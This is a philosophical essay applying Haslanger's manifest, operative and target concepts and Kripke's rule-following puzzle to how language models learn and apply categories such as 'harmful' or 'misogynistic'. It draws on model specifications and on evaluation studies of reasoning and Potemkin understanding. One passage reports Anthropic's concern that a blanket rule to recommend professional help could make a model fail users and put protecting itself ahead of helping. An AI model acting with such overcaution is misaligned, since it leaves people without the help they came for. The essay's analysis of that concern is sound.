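# Which concepts AI models use, and which their developers should want them to use

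## Stated, operative, intended and target concepts

A concept lets a thinker or a system tell one kind of thing from others. The concept of a dog, for example, includes spaniels and excludes wolves. Philosophers call the set of cases a concept applies to its extension. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also sort things into categories. A model treats one request as harmful and another as harmless, and its reply depends on which category it uses. For any such category, four things can all differ: the definition the model gives, the distinction its behaviour follows, the distinction its developers meant to teach it, and the distinction they should have taught it.

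The terms for distinguishing these concepts come mostly from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who illustrates the problem with a mistake of her own. She asked her daughter to turn down some music because it was misogynistic, then realized she was reacting to its sexually explicit lyrics. Misogyny and sexual explicitness are easy to confuse, but a song can have either without the other.

Haslanger calls the concept that people take themselves to be applying the manifest concept, which in the story is misogyny. The operative concept is the one that best captures the distinction people actually draw in practice, and hers was closer to "sexually explicit". The target concept is the one they ought to use, all things considered. In the story, that depends on her purpose, which isn't given. If she wants to keep contempt for women out of the house, the target is misogyny, and she was listening for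 the wrong thing. If she is worried about a six-year-old in the next room, explicitness may be a good thing to listen for, and her only mistake was calling it misogyny.

### Concepts and conceptions

People can share a concept and know very different things about what falls under it. Haslanger (2019), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, compares herself, a dog owner, with her dog's vet. Both can tell dogs from other animals, and their concepts have the same extension, even counting dogs that could have existed but never did. The vet can answer far more questions about dogs. A neighbour who finds dogs annoying and sorts them only into yippy and scary ones has the concept too. The three differ in their conceptions, meaning roughly what each believes about dogs and which finer distinctions each can make. A person's conception can grow throughout their life without changing which animals the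 concept applies to.

On this account, a concept's content is a division of everything there is or could be into the things that fall under it and the things that don't. Having the concept means having a cluster of abilities for working with that division: noticing, sorting, remembering, drawing inferences, and responding in step with other people. Being able to state a definition is at most one of these abilities. This makes the account easier to apply to software, because researchers can study whether a system distinguishes dogs from wolves without first settling whether it can define either. The part about responding in step with other people is harder to apply to software, especially for anyone who accepts social externalism, the view that what a speaker's words and thoughts are about depends partly on how the speaker's community uses the words.

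### Three ways to answer "What is X?"

Philosophers who ask what knowledge is, or what race is, may be doing quite different things. Haslanger (2005), in *What Are We Talking About?*, names three approaches, conceptual, descriptive and ameliorative, and a case from her son's school fits all of them. The district counts pupils as tardy if they reach homeroom after the 8:25 bell, and those who are tardy too often can be suspended. One late morning, her son Isaac told her not to worry because nobody is ever tardy on Wednesdays. He said his teacher doesn't hand in the attendance sheet until after first period that day, and marks anyone who has arrived by then as present.

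A conceptual analysis tries to work out our concept of tardiness by reflection, testing intuitions about cases against general principles until the two agree. Most people at the school would settle on the 8:25 rule. This method studies the manifest concept.

A descriptive analysis starts from cases and asks what, if anything, they have in common. Chemists found out in this way that gold is the element with atomic number 79, which nobody could have learned by reflecting on the word. Someone who applied the method to the attendance sheets in Isaac's classroom would find that the operative concept of tardiness there is arriving after about 8:25 on four days of the week, or after nine on Wednesdays.

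An ameliorative analysis examines why a school should mark pupils tardy at all, and which definition would best serve the purposes that survive scrutiny. That definition might match neither the district's rule nor the teacher's habit. Haslanger imagines a teacher defending a pupil, Sophia, who came in two minutes after the bell while the other children were still hanging up their coats. If the purpose is to stop latecomers from interrupting lessons, Sophia should count as on time. This reasoning leads to the target concept, and it requires value judgments that attendance data cannot supply.

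These projects are easy to confuse. In a later essay, Haslanger called her own discussion of race and gender "confused and confusing" about which one she was engaged in. In the school example, the manifest concept is the public one, while the operative concept is peculiar to one teacher and may differ in the classroom next door. So we can't assume that the operative concept is the real, shared concept and the manifest concept is just somebody's conception of it.

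The descriptive approach starts from a set of clear cases, but people can disagree about which cases are clear and which are mistakes. This will cause trouble with AI models too. Haslanger gives the example of an MIT rule that no student may receive an "incomplete" for a course without having submitted 80 percent of the work. Suppose that faculty often grant incompletes for less, each believing that colleagues follow the rule. Strict professors will say that the rule determines what an incomplete is and that the other grades were errors. Lenient ones will say that the practice determines it and that the rule is a fiction. Both groups have the same grade records, so looking at the records won't settle the disagreement.

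In other cases, one group's use of a word is better than another's. If most people in a community think that "evergreen" means a plant with needles, while those who work with plants also apply the word to hollies and rhododendrons, the majority is plausibly wrong about evergreens, because the people who know plants best are tracking a real difference that is worth tracking.

The right fix depends on how the manifest, operative and target concepts differ. Sometimes people have the right concept in mind but don't apply it, and they should change their practice. Sometimes their practice tracks something worthwhile but they describe it wrongly, and they should correct the description. Sometimes they know exactly what they are tracking but should be tracking something else.

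### Conceptual engineering

Ameliorative analysis has older precedents. Around 1950 Rudolf Carnap described explication, in which a philosopher or scientist replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for theoretical work. W. V. Quine adopted the idea that a definition can aim to improve on the word it defines instead of giving a synonym. Haslanger placed her project in this tradition and widened its purposes. In work published in 2000, she asked which concepts of race and gender would help people pursue justice.

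The field that grew up around such projects is now called conceptual engineering. *A Guided Tour of Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020) defines it as assessing concepts (or words, or other means of representing things), proposing improvements, and trying to get the improvements into use. Astronomers did this when they adopted a concept of planet that excludes Pluto. So did the activists who fought for a concept of rape that includes assault by a husband.

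Haslanger distinguishes two kinds of conceptual improvement. In epistemic amelioration, people come to better understand what a concept already covers, as when researchers find that poverty takes different forms in different age groups or regions. In semantic amelioration, what the concept covers changes. "Lunch" once meant a light meal at any time of day or night, and now the word also indicates roughly when the meal takes place.

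Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can move such boundaries on purpose. Herman Cappelen thinks speakers have very little control over what their words mean, partly because meaning depends on past use, which nobody can change. Haslanger is more hopeful. *Conceptual economics* (2026) rejects the engineering picture altogether, arguing that people sustain concepts through continuous shared labour and that nobody can stand outside that labour to design them. *What's wrong with conceptual amelioration* (2026) makes the more practical complaint that people who work on improving concepts overstate the effect of better concepts on social change.

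A company that builds a language model is in an unusual position in this dispute because it can retrain its model, while nobody can retrain the speakers of English. This gives the company far more influence over its model's concepts than a philosopher has over English speakers' concepts, although training gives looser control than the word suggests.

### How a model comes by its categories

Training happens in two broad stages. In the first, the developer takes an enormous amount of existing text, hides a word, has the network predict it, and adjusts the network so that its next predictions are a little better. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir (2024) illustrate this in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering* with the sentence "In the morning, I enjoy ___". "Coffee" is likely, "sunshine" less so, and "transcendental" hardly possible. The hidden word is the correct answer, so nobody has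 to label anything by hand, which makes training on this scale affordable.

A language model learns words like "harm" and "parent" from how people used them in its training text, including lazy and prejudiced uses. Nobody gives it definitions. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued "The man worked as" with "a car salesman" and "The woman worked as" with "a prostitute".

A model's operative concept may also differ from that of the people whose data it learned from. Rudolph and colleagues cite a set of images in which cooking was over 33 percent more likely to involve women than men. A model trained on those images widened the gap to 68 percent, though this is an old finding about an image model.

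Prediction can nonetheless yield concepts much like ours, at least for ordinary things. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested thousands of object concepts with a reverse dictionary task, in which the model receives a description and has to supply the word. The paper concludes that learning to predict language is enough to produce human-like conceptual representations. Objects are probably an easy case, since people disagree much more about what is harmful than about what is a chair. Nobody designs the resulting structure, which *From Found to Designed* (2026) describes as emerging in individual models. That paper also notes that only a fraction of the features that one common method extracts from a network reappear after retraining.

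The second stage, post-training, shapes how the model responds to people. Human raters or other models score its replies, and further training makes the kinds that score better more likely. Developers also write a specification of how they want the model to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic publishes new constitution for AI model Claude*, Anthropic includes the constitution in the training data and also has models use it to generate more data, for instance by simulating conversations in which the constitution's guidelines apply.

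These documents run to many pages and still leave the model to sort most cases itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists considerations that bear on harm for the model to weigh in making a judgment call, including how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect and whether they consented. In one of its examples, Claude should probably tell someone which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed, since most people who ask are curious or trying to stay safe, but should be more reluctant to give detailed instructions for making such a gas at home.

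OpenAI takes a similar approach. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that "Be honest" is "not a complete decision procedure", and the company adds sample replies to a small number of difficult prompts that lie close to an important boundary. In all other new cases, the model has to apply words like "harmful" and "honest" without a definition that covers the case. It relies on what it learned from human text, as modified by post-training.

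### Four things to keep apart in a model

Suppose that a music service asks a language model to flag misogynistic songs. Haslanger's distinction then needs one more term than it did for her:

- The stated definition is what the model produces when someone asks what "misogynistic" means. It would probably read like a dictionary entry and mention hatred or contempt.
- The operative concept is the distinction that best fits the songs the model flags and the songs it lets through.
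- The intended category is the one that the developers meant their documents and training data to teach.
- The target concept is the one that the model ought, all things considered, to use for this job.

The list omits the manifest concept, which is the concept a person thinks she is applying. People usually think they are applying the meaning they give when they define a word, so a person's definition is good evidence of her manifest concept. It is unclear whether a model takes itself to be applying anything. Even Anthropic is unsure, and Askell and colleagues write that Claude may be uncertain whether its introspective reports reflect what is happening inside it. A model's definition of misogyny is more text produced by the same training, and it could be excellent without influencing which songs the model flags. So it is an open question whether a model's stated definition ever amounts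 to a manifest concept.

The intended category has no exact counterpart in the lyrics story, because nobody set out to teach Haslanger a concept. In the school example, its counterpart is the district's 8:25 rule. Both are explicit and official, and neither is applied day to day by the people who wrote it.

OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a change in the text, or teach something the company didn't want. No training process covers every situation users will create. The reason most relevant to concepts is that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. If nearly all the misogynistic songs in the training examples were also sexually explicit, a model that had learned "explicit" instead would do well throughout training, then allow the first misogynistic song with clean lyrics. It would have Haslanger's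 mix-up, and its developers might not find out for some time.

A gap between the intended category and the target concept is harder to notice, because the model may be doing exactly what its developers wanted. The word "target" can also mislead. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "a target for where we want model behavior to go", usually zero to three months ahead of current models. In Haslanger's terms that is an intended category, because it describes the behavior the company wants, and the company may want the wrong behavior.

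Anthropic more or less says this about itself. Askell and colleagues expect that parts of their current thinking will later look misguided, perhaps deeply wrong. They also note that a rule to always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics could misfire. A model could learn this rule perfectly, so that its operative concept matched the intended one, and still fail someone who wanted a conversation and had no use for a therapist, because "emotional topic" is the wrong category for deciding when to recommend professional help. They worry that such a rule might also teach a model to be the kind of entity that puts protecting itself ahead of helping people.

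The category of bias raises the same problem less obviously. Developers put a good deal of work into "de-biasing" their models, but Rudolph and colleagues doubt the word's implication that there is a neutral state everyone would recognise. They cite a survey of the research that found people using "bias" in various ways, often without discussing what makes something a bias. A team that does this has an intended category, though a blurry one, and has not asked whether it is the right one to remove. Rudolph and colleagues treat that question as normative, separate both from finding out which concepts are in use and from the engineering that would change them.

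OpenAI treats it as a serious bug when training has taught a model something inconsistent with the Model Spec, and it responds by changing either the behaviour or the Spec. Comparing the behaviour with the Spec shows only that they differ, so to decide which to change, the company needs some view of what "harmful" or "honest" ought to cover.

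## Reading a concept off a model's classifications

The operative concept is the distinction that best fits a model's behaviour, and we can say exactly what "best fits" means. Treat the model as a function f that takes a case, such as a song, and returns yes or no. (If its answer varies from one run to the next, let f return the more common one.) A candidate concept C is another function of the same kind, which returns yes for the cases the concept covers. Then choose a distribution D, which fixes how often each kind of case comes up. The agreement between f and C is the probability that they return the same answer for a case x drawn from D:

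agreement(f, C) = P[f(x) = C(x)], with x drawn from D

In practice, a tester draws a sample of cases, asks people to judge which of them C covers, and counts how often those judgments match the model's classifications. The candidate with the highest agreement is the best available guess at the operative concept, but the result depends heavily on D.

### The same model on two sets of songs

The music service described earlier has told its model to flag misogynistic lyrics. In this example, which uses invented figures, it tests the model on 200 songs, 50 of each of four kinds.

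| Kind of song | Songs flagged | Verdicts that fit "misogynistic" | Verdicts that fit "explicit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogynistic and explicit | 48 of 50 | 48 | 48 |
| Only misogynistic | 9 of 50 | 9 | 41 |
| Only explicit | 44 of 50 | 6 | 44 |
| Neither | 2 of 50 | 48 | 48 |
| Total | 103 of 200 | 111 (55.5%) | 181 (90.5%) |

The model was told to flag misogyny, but "misogynistic" fits only 55.5 percent of its verdicts, compared with about half for a coin toss. "Explicit" fits 90.5 percent. The model seems to have the mix-up Haslanger describes, between the concept it is supposed to apply and the one it actually uses.

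Suppose the service had instead tested the model on 1,000 songs from its ordinary workload, of which 450 are misogynistic and explicit, 30 are only misogynistic, 20 are only explicit and 500 are neither. If the model flags each kind at the same rate as before, "misogynistic" fits 92.0 percent of its verdicts and "explicit" fits 95.4 percent. Someone who saw only the first figure would probably conclude that the model was working as intended, and someone who saw both might attribute the difference to careless labelling.

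The model is the same in both tests, but in the second the two concepts classify 950 of the 1,000 songs the same way, so only the other 50 provide evidence for one over the other. If two concepts disagree on a share d of the cases, and the model matches the second concept on a share q of those, then its overall agreement with the second is higher by d(2q − 1). In the first test, d is 0.5 and q is 0.85, so the gap is 35 percentage points. In the second, d is 0.05 and q is about 0.84, so the gap is 3.4 points. When the concepts disagree, the model matches "explicit" about as often in both tests, but the second sample has few songs on which they disagree.

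Changing D can even reverse the order of two candidates. On the 200 songs, "misogynistic or explicit" beats "misogynistic and explicit" by 74.5 percent to 71.5, but on the 1,000 songs the "and" concept wins by 93.9 percent to 93.5. Neither beats plain "explicit" in either test, but a tester who hadn't thought of "explicit" would pick a different winner depending on the sample. A second weakness of the method is that it only ranks candidates somebody has proposed. The model may be reacting to swear words, which nobody thought to count.

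Which D to use depends on what the service wants to know. To estimate how many wrong verdicts its listeners will get, it should test songs as they arrive, which gives an error rate of about 8 percent. To find out which concept the model uses, it should include many disputed cases in the sample. It can also commission songs for this, since a concept covers possible cases as well as actual ones. The model's concept matters to the service too, because the songs it receives may change. If songwriters start expressing contempt for women in clean language, the error rate will be far higher than 8 percent.

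### Mistakes and different concepts

"Explicit" still fails to fit 19 of the 200 verdicts. The model may be using that concept and have made 19 mistakes, or it may be using a slightly different concept. Suppose the nine clean misogynistic songs it flagged all contain a particular slur, and none of the other clean songs do. Then "explicit, or containing that slur" fits 190 of the 200 verdicts, and it would be odd to keep calling those nine flags mistakes. But a tester could also add an exception for each of the remaining ten songs, until the candidate fits every verdict. The candidate would then just be a list of what the model did, so no verdict could count as a mistake.

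The same difficulty arises with people. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, imagines someone who knows what "horse" means but who will, on a dark enough night, call a horsey-looking cow a horse. According to a crude theory, a word means whatever the speaker tends to apply it to, so this person's word means "horse or cow". The theory gets the meaning wrong and makes error impossible, because anything the speaker calls a horse counts as one. The function f records what a model tends to flag, so a tester who insisted on 100 percent agreement with f would be adopting the crude theory.

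Haslanger answers in her notes that the operative concept tracks the nearest objective type, described in the terms that make most sense of the practice. An objective type is, roughly, a set of things that have something in common besides having been grouped together. Horses form such a type, but horses plus the cows that people mistake for them at night don't, or do to a much smaller degree. It is therefore better to say that the speaker means "horse" and sometimes misapplies the word.

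The type we choose should also make sense of the practice. In Isaac's classroom the neatest type is "arrived after 8:25", but if we went by neatness alone, we would have to say that the teacher makes a mistake every Wednesday. The Wednesday exception is regular, and the late attendance sheet explains it. It would be a mistake if the same teacher once marked a latecomer present on a Tuesday because he looked at the wrong line.

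This policy is sensible but leaves a good deal to judgement. "Nearest" implies a trade-off between a tidy type and a close fit, and nobody has said how many misfits a tester should accept for a tidier description. I expect two careful testers would disagree about the slur.

Operative concepts also vary with context. Haslanger points out that American primary schools address memos to "Parents" and hold parent nights, and that in these settings the word covers step-parents, guardians, grandparents and anyone else mainly responsible for looking after a child. When the same school's nurse asks whether either parent has had heart disease, the question is about biological parents. A model's categories could shift in the same way. It could flag lyrics for being explicit when its instructions mention young children, and for showing contempt for women when it is helping a music critic. Pooling those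 classifications might produce a best-fitting concept that the model uses in neither setting. D therefore has to specify the setting as well as the songs, and the result holds only for that setting.

### Plus and quus

A tester who has fixed the setting and collected thousands of songs still faces a problem that the philosopher Saul Kripke set out in his 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the problem concerns an ordinary, rarely stated assumption that we meant something specific by our words in the past and that this settles how we ought to use them now.

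Kripke's example is addition, and Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) goes through it in detail. Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57. Somebody asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic tells you that the answer should have been 5. In the past, she says, you used "plus" for a function called quus:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

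Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. So to keep using "plus" as you always have, you should say 5.

Kripke agrees that this suggestion is crazy. But if it is false, some fact about you must make it false, and the sceptic wants to know which one. She accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 and that your memory is accurate. She also lets you consult every fact about your past behaviour and everything that has ever gone through your mind.

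The sceptic can challenge the reply that you learned a general procedure rather than a list of sums, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together. You have only ever counted heaps of limited size, so she can suggest that by "count" you meant something that also departs from ordinary counting at 57. She can do the same to any further rule you give to explain "count". The image or feeling that comes with the word "plus" doesn't settle what you meant either, because someone who meant quus could have had the same one. You might say instead that meaning addition is a basic mental state that nobody can explain in other terms, but Kripke finds this desperate because it leaves the nature of the state a mystery.

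The sceptic concludes that no fact made it true that you meant addition yesterday. If so, no fact makes it true today either, and the same goes for every other word. Kripke calls the idea that nobody means anything by any word "insane and intolerable", and spends the rest of the book trying to avoid it without claiming to have found the missing fact.

*Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (Ghojogh and Ghojogh, 2026) gives the example of a schoolroom puzzle that starts 2, 4, 8. Most people continue with 16. Someone who thinks the rule is to add 2 and 4 alternately will say 10, and a cubic formula can give 2, 4, 8 and then 7004. The same problem arises outside arithmetic. For the lyrics model, we could propose the concept "explicit if the song came out before 2030, and misogynistic otherwise", which fits every classification that "explicit" fits today.

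This problem differs from the mix-up between explicit and misogynistic songs, although the two look alike. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), which deals with both, describes a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. The network conforms to the rule that pointy ears mean a cat, and also to the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat. These features happen to go together, and a few pictures of floppy-eared cats would distinguish the two rules. Testing can't rule out quus in this way. Checking sums up to 1,000 eliminates the version that departs from addition at 57, but not the version that departs from it at 1,001.

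### Replies to the sceptic

Many people first think that they would have answered 125 if asked, and that this is what it is to mean addition. This view applies the crude theory about horses to sums, and it faces three objections.

One objection is that a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can then define a quus that differs from addition only for those numbers. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that an ordinary glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Jones might likewise have a disposition to add numbers she can never reach. Boghossian later answered that the glass would still be the same sort of thing on Alpha Centauri, whereas Jones would need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain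 she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this makes her a potential world champion.

This is less of a problem for a language model than for Jones. A network with fixed weights will classify any song short enough to fit in its input, so there is a fact about how it would classify every such song, including songs nobody has written. Testers can find out any of these facts by running the model, though they will only check a few.

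The second objection is about error, and knowing all of f doesn't help with it. Smith always forgets to carry, so she says that 19 + 19 is 28. If what she means is just whatever she is disposed to answer, she is right, and she means a function like addition without carrying. A complete table of a model's verdicts would include its mistakes, but nothing in the table would mark them as mistakes.

Kripke's third objection is that if Jones means addition, that bears on what she should answer, while a disposition only concerns what she will answer. Philosophers still disagree about how much this adds to the point about error.

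A more careful version of the reply counts only the answers people give in good conditions. The philosopher Jared Warren suggests that Jones means addition if she almost always gives the sum when clear-headed, and her share of other answers shrinks towards zero as she answers more questions. Testers do something similar when they throw out garbled lyrics before scoring a model. The objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a clear-headed Jones who gives the sum every time might mean quus and be wrong every time. To rule this out, it seems we'd have to include her meaning addition in the definition of "good conditions", which is what we were trying to establish.

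#### Simplicity and natural types

The American philosopher David Lewis thought it was essentially right to dismiss quus as a silly function, and he tried to justify doing so. In his view, some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that have them really are alike, and when our usage leaves several meanings open, we mean the most natural one. Cases of adding resemble each other more than cases of quadding do, or as he put it, "quadding is worse by a disjunction", so on his view we mean adding. Haslanger's preference for objective types seems closely related to this idea.

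The objections to Lewis are mostly about people. One is that speakers know what they mean by "plus" without working out which hypothesis about their past usage is simplest, so their knowledge can't rest on simplicity. I don't think this counts for much with a model's classifications, because nobody has such direct knowledge of what f tracks. A tester has to infer it from the verdicts, preferring simpler explanations as any scientist would. Another objection, from Boghossian, is that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions, which is awkward for addition but irrelevant to songs.

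So for a tester, the appeal to natural types works fairly well against candidates like the one that changes in 2030. It doesn't help with the original mix-up, because "explicit" and "misogynistic" are both natural ways to sort songs, and the tester has to use the disputed songs to decide between them. It also assumes that a network's categories are natural by human standards. A network might easily learn a pattern that looks like a jumble to us. In that case, our preference for tidy types would lead us to describe the pattern wrongly and dismiss whatever didn't fit our description as noise.

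#### What the system is for

Another reply appeals to what the system is for. Kripke observes that a calculating machine can jam or burn out. Whether it has malfunctioned depends on what its designer meant it to do, and the sceptic can then ask what the designer meant. Boghossian describes a version for living things, in which the dispositions that count are those a creature has when its mental machinery is working properly, and evolution determines what "properly" means.

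The lyrics model's function seems obvious. The service installed it to flag misogynistic songs, so there is good reason to call its verdicts wrong on the 41 clean misogynistic songs it let through in the first test. But that function tells us which category the service intended, and the model could fail by that standard either because it uses "misogynistic" and often misapplies it or because it uses "explicit" and rarely misapplies it. The figures strongly favour the second explanation. Philosophers have more elaborate accounts of how a function might determine what a state is about, and some of them look to the history of selection instead of the designer's wishes.

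#### What the community says

Kripke's solution is that we are entitled to credit Jones with addition when her answers agree with ours often enough and her occasional mistakes look like ours. This makes correctness depend on a community's practice. Boghossian objects to the strong form of this view, which says that the correct use of a word is whatever use the community tends to make of it. If a horsey-looking cow on a dark night can fool one person, it can fool 17,000 people like him, and then the community's word "horse" would mean "horse or cow" too. The lyrics model could have the same problem. If the people who label the test songs also mistake explicitness for misogyny, as Haslanger did with her daughter's music, their labels will agree with the model and the test will not reveal the error.

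Boghossian concludes that there are facts about what people mean, and that nobody can reduce them to facts about behaviour or dispositions. If he is right, high agreement is evidence that a system has a concept, but having the concept consists in something else. Most testers could accept this without changing how they work, but they shouldn't treat a high score as proof that a system has the concept.

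### A Kripkean test of language models

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to the evaluation of language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. A model's training data is a finite record of use, like your past sums, and so is any benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. They argue that success on both doesn't show that the model has acquired the rule that governs further cases.

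They anticipate several replies to the sceptic. Training does give a model something like dispositions, in the form of probabilities for every word in every context, but appealing to these assumes that new cases will follow the same pattern as the old ones, which is what the sceptic questions. Developers can build in a bias towards the right rule, but this doesn't give the model a general ability to follow rules. Another reply appeals to a mathematical theory of learning in the limit, in which a learner guesses that a general claim is true and gives it up on meeting a counterexample. They answer that this theory takes for granted that the words keep their meaning as the examples accumulate. On the appeal to a community, they answer that other people go on correcting a speaker, while a model under test faces only a fixed record of past judgements.

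They then ran experiments on ten open models with up to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The test closest to our songs used 500 yes-or-no geometry questions, such as whether three points lie on a line, with yes and no equally common. Each question came with the rule for deciding it, and the researchers checked the model's working as well as its answer. Llama-3.1-70B answered 80.0 percent of the questions correctly, and 69.0 percent correctly with sound working. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4 percent correctly, but only 17.6 percent with sound working. Qwen3-32B answered 62.0 percent correctly, and almost all of its right answers had sound working.

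Another experiment used 214 school word problems, each paired with a problem of the same structure about something else. One was about a woman who collects eggs, eats some, bakes with some and sells the rest, and its partner was about a laboratory that makes ceramic blanks. The models had to write a formula for the first problem and then use it on the second. Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 91.6 and 90.2 percent when they solved the second problem directly, but 86.9 and 72.0 percent when they had to use their formulas. With 13-digit quantities, Qwen3-32B's score fell to 43.5 percent, although it wrote correct formulas for as many problems as before.

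The strangest results came from addition. The researchers gave the models a step-by-step procedure, told them to write down the state of the calculation after each step, and increased the number of digits. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right at five digits and 39 of 100 at 35 digits. But it had carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of the 90 five-digit sums it got right. Asked for 55900 + 40560, it wrote out steps that led to 100000, then gave the correct answer, 96460. Across all its runs, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its written steps. So it was getting its answers in some other way, and finding out how would mean looking inside the network.

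In a separate test, the researchers trained small models on addition and then tried them on longer numbers. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, got 76 percent of sums right within that range and none right with 21 or 22 digits. This is about as close as a real system comes to having a cutoff like the 57 in Kripke's example. When the researchers added a device that marks each digit's column, the scores rose to 92 percent within the training range, 73 percent at 21 or 22 digits and 34 percent at 23 or 24. The device contains no instructions for adding or carrying, and only makes some ways of extending the examples easier to learn than others. A preference for the right sort of pattern therefore made up for much of what the examples couldn't teach, which counts in favour of Lewis's general approach, even though the engineers had to choose the preference.

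The scores date quickly. The models tested are much weaker than the best systems of late 2026, and the researchers switched off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning. Barman and colleagues also call the tests diagnostic and narrow.

I am less sure how much the experiments have to do with Kripke. His sceptic would raise the same doubt about a model that added perfectly up to a million digits. And a model that fails at 35 digits may still have the rule, because people who mean addition also make mistakes in long sums. Barman and colleagues suggest that a system with the rule should get worse gradually, while one that has learned something tied to its training range should fail abruptly. That is a reasonable way to tell a mistake from a different function, and it is the kind of judgement Haslanger's answer calls for. But they admit that longer numbers test both whether the model can represent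 the numbers and whether it can add them, and that their probes don't fully separate the two. Their own tests also cover only finitely many cases, so by their argument passing them wouldn't establish a rule either.

The geometry results are more useful for classification. They show that two systems can score similarly on yes-or-no questions even though one applies the stated rule and the other mostly doesn't. The music service could therefore ask the model to point to the lines that made it flag a song. The answer wouldn't be conclusive, given how little Qwen's written steps had to do with its sums, but it would be useful to know if the model kept pointing to sex scenes.

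### Whether speakers' judgements come first

Haslanger holds that when we look for what the clear cases of a concept have in common, our intuitions about the concept are secondary to what we find. Diaz-Leon (2012), in *Social Kinds, Conceptual Analysis, and the Operative Concept*, argues that we need those intuitions to begin the search.

Haslanger models her account on the chemists' discovery about gold. She thinks teachers believe that "parent" means a biological parent, but that their practice shows they have been talking about primary caregivers all along.

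Diaz-Leon replies that the chemist's method would give the wrong result here. If we collected clear cases of parents and looked for what they share, we would probably find that they are biological parents, since most clear cases are. We have reason to think schools mean caregivers because a teacher would welcome a stepfather at Parent Night, or a grandmother who is bringing up a pupil. We learn this by asking whom teachers do and would count as parents, in real and imagined cases, which is old-fashioned conceptual analysis. Teachers were just confused about which concept they were applying, and haven't made a discovery like the chemists'.

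Diaz-Leon considers two ways of defending the comparison. One uses the philosopher Tyler Burge's example of a patient who thinks she has arthritis in her thigh. The patient is wrong, because doctors use the word only for a disease of the joints and she defers to doctors. Perhaps teachers are wrong about "parent" in the same way. But Diaz-Leon says the patient couldn't discover her mistake just by thinking about it, while the teacher could, by considering whom she sends the memos to.

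The other way, which Haslanger proposes, is to use social theory to choose a more varied set of clear cases, including adoptive parents and step-parents. These people will have several things in common, so the theorist must still decide which type to pick, and Haslanger's default is the most objective one. Diaz-Leon doubts that this settles the question, because on some views of objectivity biological kinds rank above social ones, which would be a problem for anyone who wants the method to pick out caregivers. She thinks we need facts about how speakers use and understand the word to choose both the cases and the type.

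The lyrics example supports Diaz-Leon on the first point. Of the 480 misogynistic songs in the ordinary sample, 450 are also explicit, so someone who looked for what the obvious ones share would find both misogyny and explicitness and have no way to choose between them. The test on 200 songs works because it includes unusual cases, as she recommends. A tester can also check many more cases than a philosopher questioning a teacher can, because a model can classify thousands of invented songs.

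The comparison is harder on the second point. Diaz-Leon considers what teachers would say after enough reflection, so a teacher who turns the grandmother away but would change their mind on reflection counts as including her. The function f records only the model's first answer. A tester could have the model reconsider every song before giving a verdict, and the new verdicts might fit "misogynistic" a good deal better. There would then be two functions and perhaps two operative concepts, with no obvious reason to call the second the model's real concept. The music service doesn't need to settle this, because it only needs to know the concept behind the verdicts it acts on. If it acts on first answers because they are cheaper, the service's operative concept is "explicit", however well the model does on reflection.

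## When a model's definition and its use of a concept disagree

The music service could ask its model what "misogynistic" means before commissioning more songs. The answer would help only if a model's definition is a good guide to how it sorts cases. We usually assume this is true of people. If a pupil can define a haiku, for example, her teacher will usually assume she can recognize one without testing her on 200 poems.

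A model that explains a concept correctly may still fail to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4o clearly and correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When it had to write in that scheme, it chose words that didn't rhyme, then recognised that they didn't. The term "Potemkin understanding" comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

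### Why a few questions are enough for people

People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Somebody who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a short test will catch the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally, with functions much like the one that stood for the lyrics model. Take every string of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples, and call this set X. An interpretation is a function f that gives a string in X a 1 if it counts the string as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, f*, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people can have, so that every member of H except f* is a human misunderstanding. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S, taken from X, such that:

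for every f in H, if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

Suppose people misunderstood haiku in only two ways, by believing the pattern is 5-8-5 or by accepting any three-line poem. "Is this 5-8-5 poem a haiku?" would then be a keystone question. Both groups would say yes, so anyone who says no must have the correct interpretation.

A model might judge that a poem isn't a haiku for a reason that would never occur to a person, such as that it contains the word "the". It would pass the test but wrongly reject a large share of the haiku in English. A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers every question in a keystone correctly but still misinterprets the concept. Keystones are a valid test for models if every way a model can misinterpret a concept is also a way that some people misinterpret it.

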